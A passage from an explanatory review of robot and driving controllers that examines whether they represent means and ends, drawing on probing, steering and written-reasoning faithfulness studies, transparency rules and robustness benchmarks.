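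The measure may not suit some tasks, because its definition refers to a single target object. One of the long tasks is to put two mugs on two plates. If the calculation treats one mug as the target, it may count the other as a wrong object even when the robot moves it correctly.

On RoboTwin2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the researchers compared three of the controllers. LingBot-VA succeeded in 81.6 per cent of attempts, FastWAM in 67.3 and pi-0.5 in 44.3. But this time LingBot-VA displaced the wrong objects the most, at 0.093, against 0.005 for pi-0.5 and 0.002 for FastWAM. The figure for pi-0.5 was low partly because the robot barely moved in 95 per cent of its failed attempts. Mai and colleagues also warn that they had to infer the relevant objects from the task names. The advantage in leaving other objects alone did not carry over reliably from one set of tasks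 to the other.

Forecasting also appears to slow controllers down. On a single graphics card, LingBot-VA needed 4.7 seconds for each chunk on LIBERO and 6.4 seconds on RoboTwin2.0, while pi-0.5 needed 0.1 and 0.16 seconds. In the office, a visitor could shut the door while a robot that slow was still computing how to drive through it. But forecasting can't account for all of the difference, because both auxiliary models took longer on LIBERO than Cosmos Policy, which produces a forecast at every step. Model size and software implementation probably matter too.

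### Memorised, reactive and predictive features

Mai and colleagues also looked inside the seven controllers. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features while using only a few of them at a time. The hope is that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. They sorted the features into three types:

- *Memorised* features become active in only a few attempts, for instance with one particular arrangement of objects.
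- *Reactive* features go with what is happening now, such as grasping or lifting, across many attempts.
- *Predictive* features carry evidence of a later state or action, for instance by becoming active before the robot starts to lift.

For each feature, the researchers calculated seven statistics, including how many attempts it appears in, how long it stays active, and how closely it resembles the network's activity at later moments. They labelled about 45 features per controller by hand, then trained a simple classifier on 222 labelled examples to sort the rest. Its labels matched the hand labels for about 90 per cent of the examples it had not been trained on.

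In the activity that represents the current images, the classifier labelled 17 per cent of LingBot-VA's features as predictive, 13 per cent of VLA-JEPA's, 4 per cent of FastWAM's and 3 per cent of Cosmos Policy's. For the three controllers without a forecast, the share was between 0.3 and 1.2 per cent. The share was 53 per cent in the part of LingBot-VA that holds its imagined future.

These percentages are less reliable than their precision suggests. Only 18 of the hand-labelled features were predictive, and none came from a controller that makes no forecast, so the classifier had no example of a predictive feature from pi-0.5. One of the seven statistics should be a probability, but it averages 23 for FastWAM and 28 for X-VLA on LIBERO. The text also describes predictive features as absent from pi-0 and pi-0.5, but the results list a few.

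It is also unclear whether the features classified as "predictive" forecast anything. The classifier relies mostly on how long a feature stays active and how closely it resembles later activity. Most of a scene stays the same from one second to the next, so a feature that simply represents a mug on the table will resemble later activity too. The researchers tested the resemblance score on FastWAM and found that shuffling moments and attempts lowered it. Reversing the order of time hardly lowered it, so the score is weak evidence of forecasting.

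Cosmos Policy also complicates the link between predictive features and careful behavior. It produces forecasts by design and disturbed other objects least, yet few of its features counted as predictive. Mai and colleagues suggest that its information about the future is mixed with other information, which is possible, but the method may also have missed it. They describe all their evidence as associative. Showing that predictive features make a robot more careful would require changing those features while the robot is working.

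### What would count as acting on a forecast

In the battery robot, three findings would be easy to confuse. The network might encode that the door is shut, it might encode that the door will be open in five seconds, or it might press the button *because* it expects this to open the door.

Probes can establish the first two, though the forecast may reflect only the network's own habits. To establish the third, an experimenter has to change the network's forecast without changing the present scene, then check whether the robot acts differently.

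### Concepts that change movement

Häon and colleagues showed that activating a concept inside a vision-language-action model can change how the robot moves. Many layers of these networks add up a large set of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an activation that depends on the input. One can interpret a vector by the words it makes more likely, such as "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" for one vector in the vision-language model behind pi-0. Häon and colleagues checked ten random vectors in each layer and found recognisable themes about as often after training on robot movements as before.

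The researchers then chose 10 or 20 vectors with a common theme and held their activations at a fixed value while the robot worked. In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved about 28 per cent farther on average with a "fast" group active than with a "slow" one. Activating an "up" group had an effect in the late layers or in all layers, but hardly any in the early layers alone.

The researchers also tested pi-0-FAST on a real arm, after training it on their own demonstrations. In 75 of these, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at varying heights, which the instructions did not mention. Activating a "low" group kept the arm lower than in any other condition, while a "high" group and random groups made little difference. For speed, the researchers computed the movements that "slow" and "fast" groups would produce, but the arm carried out only the unaltered movements. The "slow" group gave smaller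 computed movements and the "fast" group changed little. Only the "low" result is therefore evidence of an effect on the arm's actual movement.

This result is surprising because the networks never got any feedback on what their movements meant. It shows that a concept a network learned from text can influence the arm. But "slow" and "low" describe how the arm should move, not what the movement will cause. The concept "slow" could make a robot press the button slowly even if the robot contained no information about the door.

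### How much the instruction matters

For the large controller, the worded instruction is the obvious candidate for a representation of the goal. Wulff and Cangelosi tested how much pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7 depend on their instructions. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions by using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction ("left" for "right"), naming an object not in the scene, or deleting the instruction. They then ran the network with the altered instruction, replaced one layer's activations with those from the run with the original instruction, and measured how much closer the output came to the recorded movement.

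Both networks reacted strongly when instructions were missing or gave reversed directions, but much less when instructions named an absent object. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the right one. If a robot treats "put the giraffe in the basket" much like "put the mug in the basket", it is probably using the scene to determine what to do. This can often succeed in LIBERO, because the layout of the objects may be enough to identify the task.

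Testing every layer in this way takes a lot of computing, so Wulff and Cangelosi used a faster approximation for most of the analysis. On selected layers, it agreed closely with the exact method for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.95) but hardly at all for pi-0.5 (0.09). In several layers of pi-0.5, the approximation put the effect of reversed directions near zero where the exact method found a large effect, so the details for that model are uncertain.

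No robot moved in this study, which always compared the output with the original demonstration. That comparison can show that the instruction influences the output, but not that the output suits the new instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi also cite work by Bryce Grant and colleagues, who found that controllers trained further on particular tasks rely almost entirely on vision. When the team removed the instruction and supplied the activations produced by the images, behaviour stayed nearly the same.

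This affects means as well as goals. Suppose every robot that reached the button in the office recordings pressed it. The large controller could then learn to press the button whenever it is in view, regardless of its instructions. It would reach the charger when told to charge, but it would be no closer than the reflex rules to representing why one presses the button.

### Predicting what happens to two mugs

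Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to separate the present scene from the effects of actions. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, on the LIBERO task with two mugs and two plates. At each of 404 moments, they stopped the simulator, ran 32 sequences of eight movements from that point, and recorded where the mugs went. One sequence was the controller's own choice, and the other 31 were variations on it.

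A linear probe on the network's last layer read the current heights of the mugs well, scoring 0.96 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same readings scored only 0.64 and 0.62 as predictions of the heights after the movements. When the researchers gave the probe a second part that received a description of the candidate movements, these scores rose to 0.95 and 0.96.

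The second part has to multiply, because the effect of a movement depends on the situation. Let *h* be 1 if the gripper is holding the mug and 0 if it isn't, and let *u* be how far the hand rises in centimetres. Then

change in the mug's height = *h* × *u*

If the hand rises 5 centimetres, the mug rises 5 centimetres if the hand is holding it and 0 if it isn't. A probe that adds an effect of holding to an effect of rising can't get both cases right without making an error when the hand stays still. In the experiment, a probe that multiplied the two scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on how far the mugs moved in each direction, while one that only added them scored between 0.80 and 0.95.

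Jeong and colleagues conclude that the network encodes "what an action will do to the objects". In the gripper example, though, the network needs to supply only *h*, which is a fact about the present. The experimenter supplies *u*, and the probe combines the two using a rule it learned from the simulator. The worry Richens and colleagues raised about trained probes is therefore more serious here than it was for Sokoban. One could test it by giving the same probe the true positions of the arm and the mugs instead of the network's activations. If the probe predicted just as well, the network would not need to encode anything beyond the present scene.

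The paper also includes a theorem that, for a broad class of physical systems, some list of numbers describing the present state allows predictions of this form to any desired accuracy. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a list.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed the network's activations to make an outcome more likely, such as a higher mug. The simplest method, pushing the activations in the direction the probe uses to read the mug's current height, had little effect and usually lowered the mug slightly. The researchers succeeded by calculating how each change in the activations would alter the movements, then using the probe to calculate how those movements would alter the outcome. Across seven outcomes, this shifted the result steadily in the intended direction at 138 of 140 moments, typically by about a centimetre. As Jeong and colleagues point out,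 being able to read a quantity from a network is different from being able to control it.

In the successful method, the researchers worked out which movements would raise the mug and then made the network produce them. This could also be done to a controller that makes no forecasts, provided one knew how its activations turn into movements, so the method's success doesn't show that OpenVLA-OFT acts on its own forecasts.

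### How far the evidence goes for each controller

These studies of what controllers represent used simulators or recordings from them, except for Häon and colleagues' experiments on a real robot arm. Lin and colleagues also ran World Pilot on a real robot, but those trials measured how often it succeeded, not what it represented.

| Controller | Encodes the present scene | Encodes what will happen | Acts because of it | Setting |
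|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes, the positions of two mugs | Only with a probe that is given the action | Not shown | One simulated task |
| OpenVLA, pi-0-FAST | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; "slow" and other concepts alter movements | Simulation; real arm for pi-0-FAST |
| pi-0, pi-0.5, X-VLA | Probably, in reactive features | Little sign of it | Not tested | Simulation |
| GR00T N1.7 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; the instruction affects movements | Recordings from a simulator |
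| Cosmos Policy | Probably | Yes, it outputs a forecast | Not tested | Simulation |
| LingBot-VA | Probably | Yes, it outputs a forecast | Built to do so, but not tested | Simulation |
| FastWAM, VLA-JEPA | Probably | Some sign of it | Not tested | Simulation |

LingBot-VA comes closest to acting because of what it predicts will happen, since it is designed to derive its movements from a predicted future. But that prediction usually includes the robot's own arm. If the battery robot predicted its arm pressing the button and the door opening, it could get the right movement by copying the predicted arm and ignoring the door. An engineer could test this by editing the prediction so that the arm still presses the button but the door stays shut. If the robot pressed the button anyway, its prediction about the door would have played no part in the decision.

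## Does writing out the means make a robot easier to understand?

A bystander can't read a forecast inside a robot's network, so some developers train robots to write what they are about to do in plain words. This is meant to let people understand what the robot is doing and correct it. How much it helps depends on what a person wants to know and on whether the words are related to the robot's movement.

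### Predicting, explaining and repairing

A visitor by the door wants to predict the robot's next action to keep out of its way. The office manager may want to know why it pressed the button. A technician who finds it in the corridor with a flat battery has to work out which part is at fault.

| Robot | Predicting the next action | Learning why it acted | Finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Read the next step of the plan | Read the entries that lead from the button to the charge | Compare the entries with the office |
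| Reflex rules | See which rule fits the current readings | Read the rule, which leaves out its purpose | Hard, since every rule may work as written |
| Cached values | Look up the highest score | Learn only that pressing scored highest | Work out which scores are out of date |
| Large controller | Run a copy on the same images | Unknown, unless its own account is accurate | Test or probe the network |

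The reflex rules do well in the first column, but only for the robot's next action. After the builders moved the button, anyone who had read the rules could tell that the robot would push it. Far fewer people would have foreseen the flat battery, because it depended on the layout of the office as well as the rules. In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small machines in which a few wires between sensors and motors produce behaviour that looks like fear or affection. He argued that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out its insides by watching it.

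The rules are also hard to repair, because after the builders' work each rule still does what it was written to do. The technician has to know that rule 3 was meant to open a door right beside the button. If the engineer left a comment in the program explaining this, the technician can find the problem quickly, even though the robot never uses the comment. Writing out the means can therefore help people without giving the robot a representation of those means.

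With a planner, the technician reads the same entries that the robot uses. If the button is broken, the entry "pressing the button opens the door" is false, and the technician will find the error by checking the entries one by one. But a planner can surprise people too, as the STRIPS shortcut with the boxes shows, and a household robot might have thousands of entries to check.

### Watching a robot's priorities

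In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether seeing a robot's inner workings helps people who know nothing about it. Their small wheeled robot roamed a room looking for people. Its reactive controller was a fixed hierarchy of priorities, such as avoiding obstacles and detecting humans. The researchers showed 45 people a video of the robot. For 23 of them, the video included a display that lit up whichever priorities and actions were active.

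Everyone then answered written questions, such as why the robot kept stopping and why its lights flashed, and the researchers scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 6. People who had seen the display averaged 3.39, and the others averaged 1.86. But 74 per cent of the first group and 68 per cent of the second said they understood the robot's objective, a difference too small to mean much in groups of this size. People without the display evidently felt they understood the robot about as well as the others did, despite their less accurate answers.

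This robot had no means-ends links to show, so a robot can become easier to understand without them. Much of the improvement probably came from the labels on the display, which were English words the designers had chosen. The questions were also about what the robot had just done, so they didn't test whether people could predict its behaviour in a new room or find a fault.

### Robots that write their steps

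A large controller has no list of priorities to display, but engineers can train it to produce text. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA to write a *chain of thought*, which is text that a model produces on the way to its answer. The model restates the task, sets out a plan, picks the current subtask, names a movement such as "move left", and then gives the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image. It outputs the movement itself last.

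On a real arm, with new objects, scenes and instructions, this raised the success rate by 28 percentage points over OpenVLA without any extra robot data. The researchers ran 314 trials with each controller. People could also use the text to correct the robot. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) report in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that rewriting the text once per attempt, based on a person's feedback, raised success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent.

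The network's written reasons should be treated with caution because of how its training text was made. Nobody had recorded what the people operating the arm were thinking. Zawalski and colleagues used a program to work out each movement from the arm's recorded positions, then gave Google's Gemini model the instruction, a description of the scene and these movements, and asked it for a plan and brief reasons. The network therefore learned from reasons that another model had made up afterwards. Those reasons may often be right, since a simple action like reaching for a mug has few likely explanations, but training on them doesn't ensure that the reasons the network writes match whatever makes it move the arm.

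Writing out the plan also takes time, since the network had to produce about 350 tokens per step instead of 7. The researchers therefore tried keeping the plan fixed for several steps. Many later systems divide the work more clearly, with one level choosing the next subtask and another moving the arm. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems. In pi-0.5, a written subtask guides the movements that follow, and Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 combines reasoning with generating movements. In the newer tau-0-VLA, the upper level keeps a record of what the robot has done and sometimes uses a world model to choose between subtasks.

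General-purpose models can now do some of this work without special training for the robot. Qin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated arm by sending movement commands and adjusting them as it went. They report that it succeeded in 22.5 per cent of attempts across 42 tasks, compared with 19.3 per cent for the best of the trained robot controllers in their comparison and 6.9 per cent for pi-0.5.

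In the office, the upper level of such a system might write "press the button". The visitor can learn from this what will happen next, but not what pressing the button achieves, so the text doesn't link a means to an end. Dividing the system into levels also doesn't guarantee that the lower level follows the text. A written subtask could have little influence when the scene already suggests what to do, like the absent objects in Wulff and Cangelosi's altered instructions.

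### Does the text cause the movement?

Text can improve a robot's performance without accurately describing how the robot chooses its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produces the action. They asked an annotator to compare the written reasoning of two versions of a driving network on 200 samples. One version had extra training that rewarded better driving. Its planned path was often closer to a human driver's even where its reasoning was no better, or was worse. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for a related mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its movements.

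One can test whether the text influences the robot by changing the text while keeping the images the same. Trinh and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA, a controller that writes a short passage before every ten movements. They used ten simulated tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the images don't reveal which task the robot should do. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning, or both, so that "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box".

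| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The controller's own | 97.3 |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5 |
| Object names swapped | The controller's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Object names swapped | Taken from a run with the correct instruction | 59.3 |

Each row covers 600 attempts. The last two rows use the same wrong instruction, so the difference of 47.8 points comes from the reasoning, and success rose on all ten tasks. The text therefore affects what the arm does, but less than Trinh and colleagues expected. Before the run, they predicted that the last row would fall 5 to 15 points short of the first, and it fell 38 points short. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from supplying the right text and how much from removing the wrong text. A run with the wrong instruction and no reasoning would separate the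 two.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), Karnik, Lee and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result with the same controller. They ran 100 attempts at LIBERO tasks with altered lighting, textures and clutter. The controller succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts with its own text, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no text. It also succeeded in 91 per cent when they reversed the written choice of action, for example by replacing "grasp" with "release". These differences could all be due to chance, but a loss of much more than 10 points would have shown up.

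The two results can be reconciled. Karnik and colleagues never changed the instruction, so the controller could manage without the text. In an earlier test by Trinh and colleagues, swapping names in the reasoning lowered performance by 19 points on the tasks that share a scene, but by only 3 to 6 points on the three other sets of LIBERO tasks, where more of the task can be inferred from the scene. Karnik and colleagues also describe the controller that Trinh's team studied as sensitive to object names but not to the order of steps or to spatial terms. The written reasoning seems to work mainly as a second instruction, which can send the arm to the right or wrong object when the images don't make clear which one is meant.

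If the battery robot worked like this, the word "button" alone might guide its arm to the button in the sentence "press the button, because it opens the door", and the rest of the sentence could be false without changing what the robot did. The main edits in both studies changed which object the text named, or what the text said about where things were and what the hand was holding or doing. They did not change a claim about what an action would lead to, so they don't show whether a written means-ends link can guide a robot.

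Karnik and colleagues also compared the text with the movement of the robot's fingers. After text announcing a grasp or a release, the fingers moved accordingly in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent, and moved less than 2 millimetres in the remaining 76.1 per cent. The lack of movement may be less of a problem than it seems, since a hand still on its way to a mug does not need to close yet. The opposite movements are harder to explain. When the text was about letting go, the fingers closed in 23.7 per cent of cases and opened in 8.7 per cent.

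Correcting the text did not help this controller either. A second network steered it towards true statements, raising the accuracy of its claims about whether it was holding something from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent. The controller's success rate barely changed, going from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent.

Other controllers may depend more on their text. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a controller called GraspVLA received an instruction for one task and reasoning for another. It carried out the task described in the reasoning in 94.2 per cent of trials and never carried out the instructed task.

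### Evidence from driving

Driving networks that write a sentence before planning a path allow a finer measurement, because researchers can change the sentence and see how far the path moves. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four such networks in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blacked out the cameras.

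In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the sentence to state a different decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average, or 19 per cent of the effect of blacking out the cameras. Deleting the sentence moved it by only half a centimetre. In AutoVLA, tested on the same scenes, deleting the reasoning moved the path by 0.67 metres, while negating the stated decision moved it by only 0.04 metres. AutoVLA seems to depend more on having some text than on what the text means.

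Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak. This may slightly understate the link in Alpamayo-1.5, since blacked-out cameras are an extreme comparison. The rewritten sentence also shifted the end of the model's path by 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

They also checked whether the car's path ended up on the side the text named. AutoVLA's did in 66 of 74 scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155. So AutoVLA's text describes its path more accurately, even though its path depends less on what the text means. One likely reason is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the sentence and the turn. Many of Alpamayo-1.5's sentences may describe small nudges around an obstacle, and a bend in the road could easily move the path further in the other direction.

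AutoVLA's text would be more useful to a passenger who wants to know where the car is about to go, while Alpamayo-1.5's would be more useful to an engineer who wants to correct the car by editing its text. Karnik and colleagues found that such corrections can work. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 was about to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. Given a corrected sentence, it slowed to a stop. Across 300 difficult simulated drives, steering the text towards correct statements reduced collisions from 46 to 32. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that contradictory reasons did not change the same network's path, but it tested this on only one scene.

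*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study by the carmaker Li Auto, reports the largest effect. The network in the study writes its reasoning and then gives a navigation command, such as a direction. With its own reasoning, it had an F1 score of 72.1 per cent. The score fell to 11.8 per cent when the researchers replaced that reasoning with an unrelated text, and to 16.8 per cent when they randomly reversed the direction words in the network's own text.

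They conclude that the reasoning strongly controls the decision. But the same edits hardly affected the network's other task, drawing a path to a target. The path's average error was 1.83 metres with the network's own reasoning, 2.00 with the unrelated text and 1.88 with reversed directions. The network can more or less copy a navigation command from the reasoning, since the command is itself a word, but it has to fit a path to the road in the images.

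Lin, Zhou and colleagues also trained networks to choose an action first and explain it afterwards. On a set of 90 LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 62.0 per cent of attempts without reasoning, 67.1 per cent when it reasoned first and 69.2 per cent when it explained last. The first figure comes from an earlier study, so that comparison is less exact. Learning to explain seems to have improved the network even though the explanation came too late to affect the action. An explanation written last may still be accurate, but editing it can't correct the movement it describes. A developer who cares only about the success rate may therefore prefer explanations that people can't use to steer the robot.

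Foutter and colleagues tried to train a driving network to make its written reasoning more faithful. They built a second network that checks whether each part of the reasoning follows from the part before and whether the action fits, then rewarded the driving network for passing these checks. The driving network became more responsive to rare situations that the researchers created by editing images. They acknowledge that passing every check doesn't prove faithfulness, because a network could write consistent reasoning and still compute its action in some other way.

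### Forecasts as explanations

A robot could also explain itself by stating the result it expects. *AWM-VLA* (Lanji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller to predict what will happen to individual objects and presents the predictions as short statements such as "door opens". For the battery robot, such a statement would be closer to a means-ends link than "press the button", because it names what the action should achieve.

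Human raters preferred these explanations in 83.1 per cent of cases, compared with 62.4 per cent for an earlier method that forecasts the scene as a whole. But people may well prefer an explanation that plays no part in the robot's choice. The controller's success rate on simulated kitchen tasks fell from 58.9 to 56.4 per cent when the researchers left the object forecasts out of its training. The forecasts therefore seem useful to learn, but only an intervention on them could show that they guide the arm. The paper also credits several well-known systems to the wrong authors, which is a reason to wait for independent confirmation of its figures.

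### What the rules require

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will require some machines, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, for example by stating what they are going to do and why. The requirement is among the ergonomics rules in Annex III and applies to machines that have fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour or logic and operate with some autonomy.

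The requirement probably doesn't apply to the reflex rules, since they don't evolve, or to a planner whose entries only a technician can change. It more plausibly covers the trial-and-error robot, at least if that robot keeps learning while in service. A large controller that finished training before it was sold is a less clear case.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineers' association IEEE approved in 2021, grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, bystanders, accident investigators and other groups. For users, level 3 requires a way to ask the robot why it has just done something, and level 4 requires a way to ask what it would do in a given situation. Under the standard, the information should also be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour.

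A robot without represented means could meet much of this. The reflex robot could display "battery below 25, button in view: pushing", which would accurately state what caused the push. For level 4, a program could feed imaginary readings into the rules and report the result. The engineer could also attach the words "to open the door" to rule 3 to tell operators the purpose of the push. Those words would usually be accurate, but if the button failed, the robot would keep displaying them even though the door stayed shut. A planner's explanation and behaviour would both change as soon as someone corrected its entry about the button.

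The large controller could produce a fluent reason for every movement, and an operator might well find it the easiest of the four to understand. The Machinery Regulation's wording includes no test of whether a stated reason is the real one. IEEE 7001 is stricter, and DeepThinkVLA would have trouble meeting it, since its fingers went against the text more often than they followed it. An assessor could not discover this from the text alone, and would have to compare the text with the movements or edit it and watch how the arm responded.

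## Does representing the means make a robot more reliable?

A robot can accurately describe its movements and still never reach its charger. Long errands test reliability most, because small chances of failure add up over many steps.

### Twenty steps

Suppose an errand has 20 steps, the robot succeeds at each step 98 per cent of the time, and a single failure ruins the errand. The chance of finishing is

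0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about one errand in three fails. Now suppose the robot notices every failure and tries that step once more, with the same chance of success as before. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a chance of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The chance of finishing becomes

0.9996²⁰ ≈ 0.99

Retrying adds little work, since the robot makes only about two extra attempts in every five errands. But the full benefit depends on the robot noticing every failure and on the second attempt being independent of the first. If the robot notices only half of its failures, each step's chance of success is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.9898, and the chance of finishing the errand falls to 81 per cent. The figure is the same if the robot notices every failure but half of them have a lasting cause, such as a dead button, that makes the second attempt fail too.

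To notice that a step has failed, the robot needs a record of what the step should have achieved, such as "door open" for pressing the button, to compare with its sensor readings. It doesn't need a plan for the whole errand, but it must be able to observe the result. Gao and colleagues give the example of washing a cup, where a robot can make all the right movements without getting the cup clean.

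A reflex rule can make a robot try again without a plan or a record of the last result. Under the rule "If not holding the can, grasp", the robot tries again after a miss because the condition is still true. If failures are due to chance, this works better than a single retry, since the robot keeps trying until it succeeds. But if the cause is lasting, the robot never stops, because the rule treats every attempt as if it were the first.

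### Why the door is still shut

A battery robot in front of a shut door may have failed in several ways, and each calls for a different response.

| What happened | What failed | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The robot pushed the wall beside the button | Sight | Looking again from closer |
| The robot's finger slipped off the button | Movement | Pushing again |
| The button went in, but the door stayed shut | The link from button to door | Another way in |
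| The robot never tried the button | Possibly a missing means-ends link | Showing the robot what the button does |

A robot that checks both whether the button went in and whether the door opened can tell whether its finger slipped or the button doesn't work. With only one check, the cause of a failure is often unclear. For example, Gao and colleagues note that after a missed grasp, the robot may have had an outdated position for the cup, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late.

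Most tests of learned controllers under changed conditions vary what the robot sees or where it has to reach, but leave the links between actions and results the same. A low score on these tests may therefore have nothing to do with means-ends links.

### Learned controllers under changed conditions

The usual LIBERO tests closely resemble the demonstrations on which controllers train. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered the objects, their starting positions, the instructions, the surroundings and the tasks themselves. Controllers that had succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time fell to 0 per cent on some of the altered tests. OpenVLA and pi-0 fell to 0 once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while pi-0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for its usual place and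 closed its gripper there. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm moved almost as before.

When a robot arm grasps at air, its controller has not checked where the bottle is, but this doesn't tell us whether the controller represents what grasping a bottle achieves. In the test that comes closest to showing a missing link between means and end, a controller could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when one instruction asked for both. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it did not understand the temporal or causal structure connecting the two tasks. But putting a bowl on a stove isn't a means of turning the stove on, so the controller may just have had trouble with an unusually long instruction.

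*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten controllers under seven kinds of change. Moving the camera lowered pi-0's success rate from 94.2 to 15.8 per cent, and starting the arm in a different posture lowered it to 6.6 per cent. The same changes lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1 per cent to 59.7 and 37.2 per cent respectively. New lighting and backgrounds generally lowered success less, partly because many of the controllers also used a wrist camera, which gave a steadier close-up view.

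Rewording the instructions hardly affected some controllers because they made little use of the instructions in the first place. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one set of tasks with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, its success fell almost to zero, and controllers often still fetched the original object. These results show serious problems with sight, movement and following instructions, which are enough to make a robot unreliable whether or not it represents its means.

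### Do controllers that forecast fall less?

Newer controllers are less affected by such changes. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them on LIBERO-Plus and on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar set of changes for two-armed robots. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) added changes in the middle of a task, such as moving the target, blocking the arm's path or interrupting the camera feed. These lowered the success rates of 17 controllers by an average of 26.5 percentage points. The table gives success rates before and after the changes, with the fall in brackets.

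| Controller | Forecast | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | None | 96.9 to 85.7 (11.2) | 78.4 to 58.6 (19.8) | 93.3 to 73.8 (19.5) |
| X-VLA | None | 98.1 to 71.4 (26.7) | 65.6 to 53.1 (12.5) | 95.0 to 66.0 (29.0) |
| Cosmos Policy | While acting | 98.5 to 82.2 (16.3) | Not tested | 97.5 to 72.2 (25.3) |
| LingBot-VA | While acting | Not tested | 92.1 to 74.2 (17.9) | 98.5 to 81.8 (16.7) |
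| FastWAM | In training only | Not tested | Not tested | 97.8 to 70.1 (27.6) |

World-action models, controllers that learn to forecast, don't consistently lose less performance when conditions change. LingBot-VA scored 15.6 points higher than pi-0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, but it was already 13.7 points ahead without the changes. When changes came during the task, LingBot-VA's score dropped the least of all 17 controllers. When the changes were in place from the start, FastWAM, another world-action model, had the largest drop, at 41.8 points, compared with 26.6 for pi-0.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute pi-0.5's strong results to its varied training data, which seems plausible.

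Forecasting controllers also differ widely in their scores. *Faster-WAM* (2026) describes a controller that scored 26.8 points higher on LIBERO-Plus than FastWAM, although both start from the same pretrained video network. The score of another world-action model, described in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), fell from 98.4 to 8.8 per cent on LIBERO-PRO when objects changed places. Even the same controller can get quite different scores in different papers. *ResWAM* (2026) reports 71.5 per cent for Cosmos Policy on LIBERO-Plus, about 11 points lower than Zhang and colleagues report, so small differences between controllers in different papers mean little.

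Controlled comparisons are more favourable to forecasting. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) reports clear gains from adding forecasting, especially on long tasks and in moving scenes. The controller in *Flex-π* (2026) can act with or without a forecast. Forecasting helped when the robot, wording, image noise or layout changed, but hurt when the camera, lighting or background changed. Zhang and colleagues think that even partly learning how scenes change can make a controller more robust. They cite VLA-JEPA, which forecasts only in training and scored 77.9 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, but they did not test a version of it trained without forecasts, and pi-0.5 scored higher.

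One can also give a controller an explicit description of the current scene. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) trained a small controller that receives a list of objects and their positions as well as a summary of the images. It scored 0.72 overall on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 0.53 for pi-0.5, the best earlier controller. On the tests with moved objects or changed tasks, it averaged 0.55, while no earlier controller exceeded 0.11. Part of that lead comes from the instructions, since pi-0.5's score on changed tasks rose from 0.01 to 0.26 when it received the same instructions as the new controller. Singh and Kanjilal also trained their controller on about 130,000 simulated demonstrations with rearranged objects, so the list accounts for only part of the lead. The list also doesn't include how actions affect the objects.

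### Physical robots

Simulators poorly reproduce the slipping, worn parts and delays that affect real robots. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that DreamZero, a large world-action model, generalised more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models to new tasks and surroundings on real robots. This is the strongest claim for forecasting outside a simulator, but it comes from DreamZero's own developers. Zhang and colleagues left DreamZero out of their comparison, partly because retraining it for their benchmarks would have cost too much.

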